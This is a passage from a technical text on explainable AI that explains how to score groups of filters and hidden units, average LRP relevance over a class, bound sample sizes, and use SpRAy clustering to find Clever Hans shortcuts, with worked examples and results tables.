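Scoring filters in groups avoids having to interpret each one separately. Ellis, Miller and Calhoun (2022) did this in *A Systematic Approach for Explaining Time and Frequency Features*, with a network that identifies sleep stages from a single EEG electrode. They used 214,562 thirty-second samples from 78 healthy people.

The network's first layer had 30 filters, each covering two seconds of the signal. This is long enough to show recognisable brain waves, so the researchers could calculate which frequencies each filter picked up and sort the filters into three groups. Three filters mainly detected waves at the lower end of the beta range (12 to 25 Hz), 16 mostly detected faster waves, and 11 detected slow ones.

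They scored each group in two ways. For ablation, they replaced the group's filters with zeros and measured the change in the F₁ score for each sleep stage. For LRP, they used the positive-only rule and calculated the group's share of the relevance in the first layer.

The two methods ranked the groups in the same order for REM sleep and the two deeper stages of non-REM sleep, with the slow-wave group first in all three. The group of 3 came second for the middle stage of non-REM sleep, which makes sense because that stage often contains sleep spindles, short bursts of waves at around 12 to 14 Hz. The rankings differed for wakefulness and the lightest stage of sleep. The network recognised the lightest stage poorly, with an average F₁ score of about 39%, so we can't learn much from either ranking about what identifies it.

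The LRP scores also include a questionable correction for group size. Ellis and colleagues multiplied each group's share by the fraction of filters outside the group. Suppose all 30 filters had the same relevance:

| Filters in the group | Share of relevance | After the correction | Share divided by number of filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.100 | 0.090 | 0.033 |
| 16 | 0.533 | 0.249 | 0.033 |
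| 11 | 0.367 | 0.232 | 0.033 |

The small group would still look much less important than the others, even though its filters were just as relevant. The corrected score compares neither typical filters, as dividing by the number of filters would, nor whole groups, as the uncorrected shares would.

Ellis and colleagues then tested what made each group important by removing one frequency range at a time from its filters. Removing the beta range from the group of 3 had its largest effect on the middle stage of non-REM sleep, which supports the spindle explanation. Removing any single range had little effect on wakefulness, although the group of faster-wave filters was important for that stage. The network may have relied on the shapes of the waves or on several ranges at once.

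### Language-specific units

Language models have no convolutional filters, but we can score their hidden units in much the same way. To find its language-specific units, *CRANE* calculates the relevance of each unit in LLaMA2-7B, a language model from 2023, for many English, Chinese and Vietnamese texts. It then measures the *kurtosis* of each unit's values in each language:

kurtosis = average of (R − μ)⁴ / σ⁴

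Here μ is the mean relevance and σ the standard deviation. Kurtosis is high when most values are close to the mean and a few are extreme. The method selects units whose kurtosis is high for one language compared with the others. Kurtosis measures importance only indirectly, because a unit that mattered equally in every Vietnamese text would have no extreme values and the method could miss it.

The researchers tested the selected units by setting their outputs to zero and giving the model multiple-choice questions in each language. These are the percentages of correct answers:

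| Units switched off | English | Chinese | Vietnamese |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8 | 34.7 | 37.2 |
| English set | 34.8 | 28.0 | 28.1 |
| Chinese set | 43.7 | 33.1 | 33.4 |
| Vietnamese set | 35.2 | 28.2 | 22.3 |
| Random set, same size as the Chinese set | 43.8 | 31.7 | 36.0 |

Switching off the Vietnamese set lowered accuracy most in Vietnamese, but also lowered it by more than 10 points in English. Guessing would get about 25% of the four-option questions right. Switching off the English set removed about half of the model's advantage over guessing in English but about three quarters of it in Vietnamese, so those units are hardly specific to English. Switching off the Chinese set lowered Chinese accuracy by less than switching off a random set did, although *CRANE* describes its advantage over random sets as consistent.

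The results differed on a test with open-ended answers. Switching off the Chinese set harmed Chinese the most, but switching off the Vietnamese set harmed Vietnamese less than it harmed the other two languages. The best evidence for language-specific units comes from the chat version of the same model, where switching off the same Vietnamese units lowered the multiple-choice score in Vietnamese from 40.7% to 28.7% and the scores in English and Chinese by only 2 to 3 points.

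## From one decision to a whole class

Yeom and colleagues pruned filters using relevance summed over a set of reference images, so each score covered many decisions. We can combine scores for colours and spectral bands in the same way, to say how much green matters to a whole class rather than to one picture. The result depends on which images we include, which output we explain and how we combine the scores.

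### A second image

Suppose the example network receives a second image of the same class, with pixels (3, 2) and (4, 1). Red exceeds green at both pixels, so filter A outputs 1 and 3, while filter B outputs 2 and 1. The score is 2 × 4 + 3 = 11. LRP-0 assigns 6 and 8 to red at the two pixels, and −2 and −1 to green.

| | First image | Second image | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class score | 7 | 11 | 9 |
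| Red, signed sum | 6 | 14 | 10 |
| Green, signed sum | 1 | −3 | −1 |
| Green, share of the score | 0.143 | −0.273 | −0.065 |
| Green, absolute sum | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The signed means for red and green, 10 and −1, add up to the mean score of 9 because averaging preserves conservation. Green's net contribution therefore averages −1 point.

The mean share of −0.065 gives both images equal weight, whatever their scores. If we instead divide green's total of −2 by the total score of 18, we get −0.111. The result differs because the second image's higher score gives it more weight.

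The mean absolute sum of 3 shows that green was equally active in both images, which isn't visible from the other two means. It doesn't show whether green counted for or against the class.

### Which images and which output

Suppose a rival class always scores 9. The network then gets the first image wrong and the second one right. If we average only over correctly classified images, green scores −3 instead of −1, and red scores 14 instead of 10.

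Averaging over correct decisions shows how the network recognises the class when it succeeds, while averaging over all images of the class also includes its failures. Images that the network wrongly assigns to the class are worth averaging separately, since they may contain a misleading cue without the object.

We should explain the same class output for every image. If we explained whichever class the network predicted, the first image would contribute relevance for the rival class, and the average would mix evidence for two classes.

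### Whether to normalise each image

Starting LRP from 1, as Yeom and colleagues did, has the same effect as dividing every relevance by the class score. This stops high-scoring images from dominating the average, but low-scoring ones can dominate instead, because the shares become very large when red and green nearly cancel. Dividing by the sum of the absolute values keeps each share between −1 and 1.

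Normalising is useful when the scores themselves change for reasons that have nothing to do with the question. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, studied networks learning to play the video game Breakout, in which a paddle bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. Better-trained networks predicted higher rewards and so had more relevance to distribute. The group therefore measured the relative relevance of each object:

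r = (relevance on the object / relevance in the whole frame) × (area of the frame / area of the object)

They averaged this over 500 frames and six training runs. The ball became important first and the paddle soon after. The gaps at the sides of the wall became important later, around the time the networks began to use the efficient strategy of digging tunnels there.

Gradient maps of the same frames never highlighted the tunnels. Lapuschkin and colleagues consider the LRP results clearer, but the gradient measures how sensitive the predicted reward is to changes in the frame. It was large near the ball because moving the ball would have changed the predicted reward most.

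### Mean, median or frequency

With only two images, the mean and the median are the same. Suppose instead that green's signed sums in five images are 1, 1, 1, 1 and −9. The mean is still −1, but the median is 1, and green supports the class in four of the five images.

Of the mean, the median and the frequency of a high rank, only the mean preserves conservation, but one extreme image can change its sign. The median describes a typical image but not rare ones, however large their scores. The frequency of a high rank, such as the fraction of images in which a band comes first, does not depend on the scale of the scores, but that fraction would be zero for a band that always comes a close second.

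In *REACH*, Ngorima, Helberg and Davel (2026) combined averages with ranks for a network used in communication between vehicles. The network estimates how a radio signal changes on its way to the receiver. Engineers call this path a channel, which is unrelated to the input channels of an image. The input is a grid of 5,200 values, two for each combination of 52 frequencies and 50 time steps.

The network has as many outputs as inputs, so the researchers explained the sum of the squared outputs. They took the absolute value of gradient × input and averaged it over 500 frames for each of six simulated types of radio path, at each of three noise levels. They kept an input value if it was in the top quarter for all six types at one or more noise levels.

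This left 1,020 values, or 19.6% of the input. If the rankings had been unrelated, only about four values would have passed. The selection included all 400 values from the pilots, reference signals the receiver already knows.

Ngorima and colleagues tested their selection by training new, smaller networks on it and on other sets of 1,020 values. The table gives the mean squared error for each set at the middle noise level, relative to the error for their selection.

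| Values used for training | Overlap with the REACH selection | Relative error |
|---|---|---|
| REACH selection | 100% | 1 |
| Random | 19% | 1.85 |
| All pilots, the rest random | 47% | 1.25 |
| Largest input values | 38% | 7.0 |
| Largest gradients | 94% | 0.95 |
| All 5,200 values | | 0.49 |

The selection clearly beat the random ones, though much of its advantage came from including the pilots. Selecting by the gradient alone worked about as well as selecting by gradient × input. Using the full input still halved the error, so the discarded values also held useful information. As with ROAR, these results describe the retrained networks, not the original one.

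Relevance was less useful for choosing filters. After further training, networks that kept the convolutional outputs with the highest relevance did no better than those that kept a random set.

A rule that requires inputs to rank high under every condition also discards any input that is decisive under one condition but irrelevant under the others.

### How many images an average needs

When the researchers rebuilt the REACH selection from training frames for the three types of radio path the network had trained on, all the pilots stayed, but only 75% of the other selected values did. Even 500 frames per condition were not enough to settle the borderline cases.

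*Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions*, the 2025 paper by Binder and colleagues, calculates how many samples guarantee a given precision. It studies averages over randomly altered copies of one image, with changed colours or added noise. But the formula it uses, Hoeffding's inequality, requires only independent samples and values with known limits, so we can also apply it to images drawn at random from a class:

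m = range² / (2t²) × ln(2/δ)

With m images, the average is within t of its long-run value with a probability of at least 1 − δ. The range is the difference between the highest and lowest values that an attribution can take. The paper proves limits on this range for a network with n layers, if LRP starts from a total relevance of 1:

| Rule | Range |
|---|---|
| z-plus (LRP-αβ with β = 0) | 1 |
| LRP-αβ with β > 0 | 2ⁿ⁻¹ × (1 + 2β) × (1 + β)ⁿ⁻¹ |

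LRP-γ also has a limit, but it requires a large enough γ. At every unit with any positive contributions, the negative contributions must add up to less than √γ times the positive ones. With γ = 100, for example, they must add up to less than ten times the positive ones.

Under z-plus, a colour's total share also lies between 0 and 1, so the formula works for channel scores. We need 738 images to estimate one colour's mean share to within 0.05 with 95% probability, and 1,251 to estimate the mean shares of all 13 bands of a satellite image to within 0.05 at once with the same probability. Halving the permitted error quadruples the number of images needed.

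The guarantee is much less useful for single pixels. In an image with 3,072 input values, the average share is about 0.0003, so an error of 0.05 would be more than 150 times that size. Reducing the error to 0.0001 would take about 184 million images. With β = 1 and 16 layers, the range is about 3.2 billion, so no practical number of images is enough even for channel scores.

These are worst-case limits, and real attributions usually vary much less. Binder and colleagues measured the variation on 1,000 ImageNet photographs by comparing two averages, each over a separate set of altered copies. On ResNet-50 with 100 copies in each set, the difference was 655 to 1,796 times larger for squared gradients than for z-plus.

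Most of that gap came from the different scales of the two methods. When the researchers rescaled all the averages to the same length, the difference for squared gradients was only about 3 times as large as for z-plus, and about 1.3 times as large as for LRP-αβ with β = 1. Z-plus still has a real advantage, but its maps depend very little on a network's later layers, so an average can settle quickly without revealing much about the class.

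### Why an average may describe no actual decision

Averaging over more images makes the mean more precise without making it representative of individual images. Green contributed 1 point in one example image and −3 in the other, so its mean of −1 matches neither.

Lapuschkin and colleagues give an example with photographs of ships. Their neural network relied on the wheelhouse in some pictures and on the sails or the bow in others. The average of the heatmaps highlighted the centre of the image, so nobody could tell from it that the network used sails.

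Explaining an average image doesn't solve the problem. The average of the two example images has pixels (2, 2) and (3.5, 1) and a score of 8, which LRP-0 divides into 7 for red and 1 for green. Averaging the LRP-0 scores of the two separate images gives 10 for red and −1 for green, so green's sign is different. Filter A is off at the first pixel of the average image, although it is on at that pixel in the second image.

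### Grouping the maps

If a network uses several strategies for one class, we can sort the images into groups with similar maps before averaging. Lapuschkin and colleagues call their version of this *Spectral Relevance Analysis*, or SpRAy. It works as follows:

1. Compute an LRP map for every image of interest.
2. Shrink the maps to the same small size.
3. Measure how similar each map is to the others and use spectral clustering to find groups.
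4. Look at example images from each group to work out what its maps have in common.

Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, give a common formula for the similarity of two maps hᵢ and hⱼ:

sᵢⱼ = exp(−‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖² / 2σ²)

The similarity is 1 for identical maps and approaches 0 for very different ones. The parameter σ sets how quickly it falls. If S is the table of similarities and D is a diagonal matrix whose entries are the row sums of S, spectral clustering calculates the eigenvalues of I − D⁻¹S. When the maps form completely separate groups, the number of zero eigenvalues equals the number of groups. Real groups overlap a little, so the method looks for a few eigenvalues near zero followed by a large jump.

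The best-known result concerns PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs. About a fifth of its horse pictures had a tag naming their source, usually in the bottom left corner. A classifier had learned to use the tag, and SpRAy found four groups of horse maps:

- horses and riders
- the tag in upright pictures
- the tag in wide pictures
- hurdles and other surroundings of horse riding

The tag accounts for two of the groups, probably because shrinking upright and wide pictures to the same shape put it in different places. The number of groups can therefore differ from the number of strategies.

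The maps alone would be weak evidence, but the researchers also edited the pictures. When they removed the tag from a horse picture, the classifier no longer recognised the horse, and when they added the tag to a picture of a sports car, the classifier labelled it a horse. The classifier was a Fisher vector model, an older design that is not a neural network. Removing the tag from the same horse picture had no effect on a neural network.

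This kind of shortcut is called *Clever Hans*, after a horse that seemed to understand questions. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recounts that Hans was reading the questioners' facial expressions and could not answer when he couldn't see their faces.

An ordinary average would also have revealed the tag, because the tag was always near the bottom of the picture, and the average horse map had clear relevance there. The median might not have shown it. If the tag received 80% of the relevance in a fifth of the pictures and none in the rest, its mean share would be 16% but its median share would be zero.

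SpRAy was more useful for finding a shortcut in the neural network that the researchers had missed when they inspected maps from all 20 classes by eye. The network accepted only square images, so the researchers had padded the pictures by repeating the pixels at the borders. For aeroplanes, the padding was usually plain blue sky, and the network had learned to use it. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output.

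### Can others find and fix such shortcuts?

Delzer and Bender tested SpRAy under harder conditions. They trained ResNet-18 networks on nine sets of images, each with a known shortcut. For example, one network had to recognise smiles, but most smiling faces had a bold watermark and most others a faint one. Eight of the sets each had only 1,000 images for training and validation, including ten with the rarest combination of class and cue.

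The shortcuts were hard to notice from accuracy alone. One network had to judge the brightness of a small square, but the background brightness nearly always matched the right answer. The network scored 97.5% on validation images with the same pattern and 51.1% on test images without it.

SpRAy sorted the images of squares almost perfectly. On the faces, it assigned 30 unsmiling pictures to the bold-watermark group, but only 20% of them belonged there. In another set, hair colour was linked to gender, but SpRAy often grouped the maps by background colour instead. The researchers got usable labels for five of the nine sets.

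They usually had to draw the groups by hand on a plot of the maps, because automatic clustering almost never worked. They also knew which shortcut they were looking for, so someone searching for an unknown one would probably do worse.

They then used the groups to correct the networks. *RR-ClArC* finds a direction in the network's hidden activations that corresponds to the cue, and trains the network to be less sensitive to that direction. This requires labels showing which images contain the cue. *CFKD* works without these labels by editing images until the network's decision changes. A teacher then judges whether the class has really changed. If it hasn't, *CFKD* adds the edited image to the training data with its original label.

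The table shows accuracy in per cent, averaged over the four combinations of class and cue.

| Image set | Uncorrected | RR-ClArC, true labels | RR-ClArC, SpRAy labels | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, two rare groups | 51.1 | 79.6 | 86.8 | 94.5 |
| Squares, one rare group | 68.1 | 92.4 | 90.4 | 91.5 |
| Smiles, two rare groups | 51.3 | 68.7 | 57.0 | 79.6 |
| Cancer tissue, one rare group | 75.4 | 75.1 | 75.8 | 75.4 |
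| Ovarian follicles | 72.5 | 79.8 | 68.8 | 83.9 |

CFKD did best on six of the nine sets when the other methods had the true labels, but its teacher was a network trained on balanced data, which the other methods did not have. Bender also helped develop CFKD, so a test by an independent group would be useful.

RR-ClArC was sensitive to its settings, and the researchers had little data for choosing them. In most sets, the validation data contained only two images from each rare group. On the follicles, RR-ClArC with SpRAy labels made the network worse.

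These results support using SpRAy to find possible shortcuts, which we can then test by editing images, but failing to find a suspicious group doesn't prove that a network has no shortcut.

### Reporting a class score

A class score should come with its spread, its sample size and its sign. For the two example images, a report could look like this:

| LRP-0, 2 images | Red | Green |
|---|---|---|
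| Mean signed sum | 10 | −1 |
| Lowest and highest | 6, 14 | −3, 1 |
| Images with a positive sum | 2 | 1 |
| Mean absolute sum | 10 | 3 |

The standard deviation of green's signed sums is 2.8. Dividing it by the square root of the number of images gives a standard error of 2, twice the size of the mean. Two images are therefore too few to tell whether green usually helps or hurts the class.

The sample size should be the number of independent cases. The thousands of samples in the insomnia study came from only 22 people, so its averages are less certain for new patients than if each sample had come from a different person. Similarly, neighbouring frames of a video add little new information.

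Variation between images is different from variation between training runs, such as the sign flips in the EEG heartbeat study. If a claim is about a type of network rather than one trained copy, the report should give the score for each training run separately.
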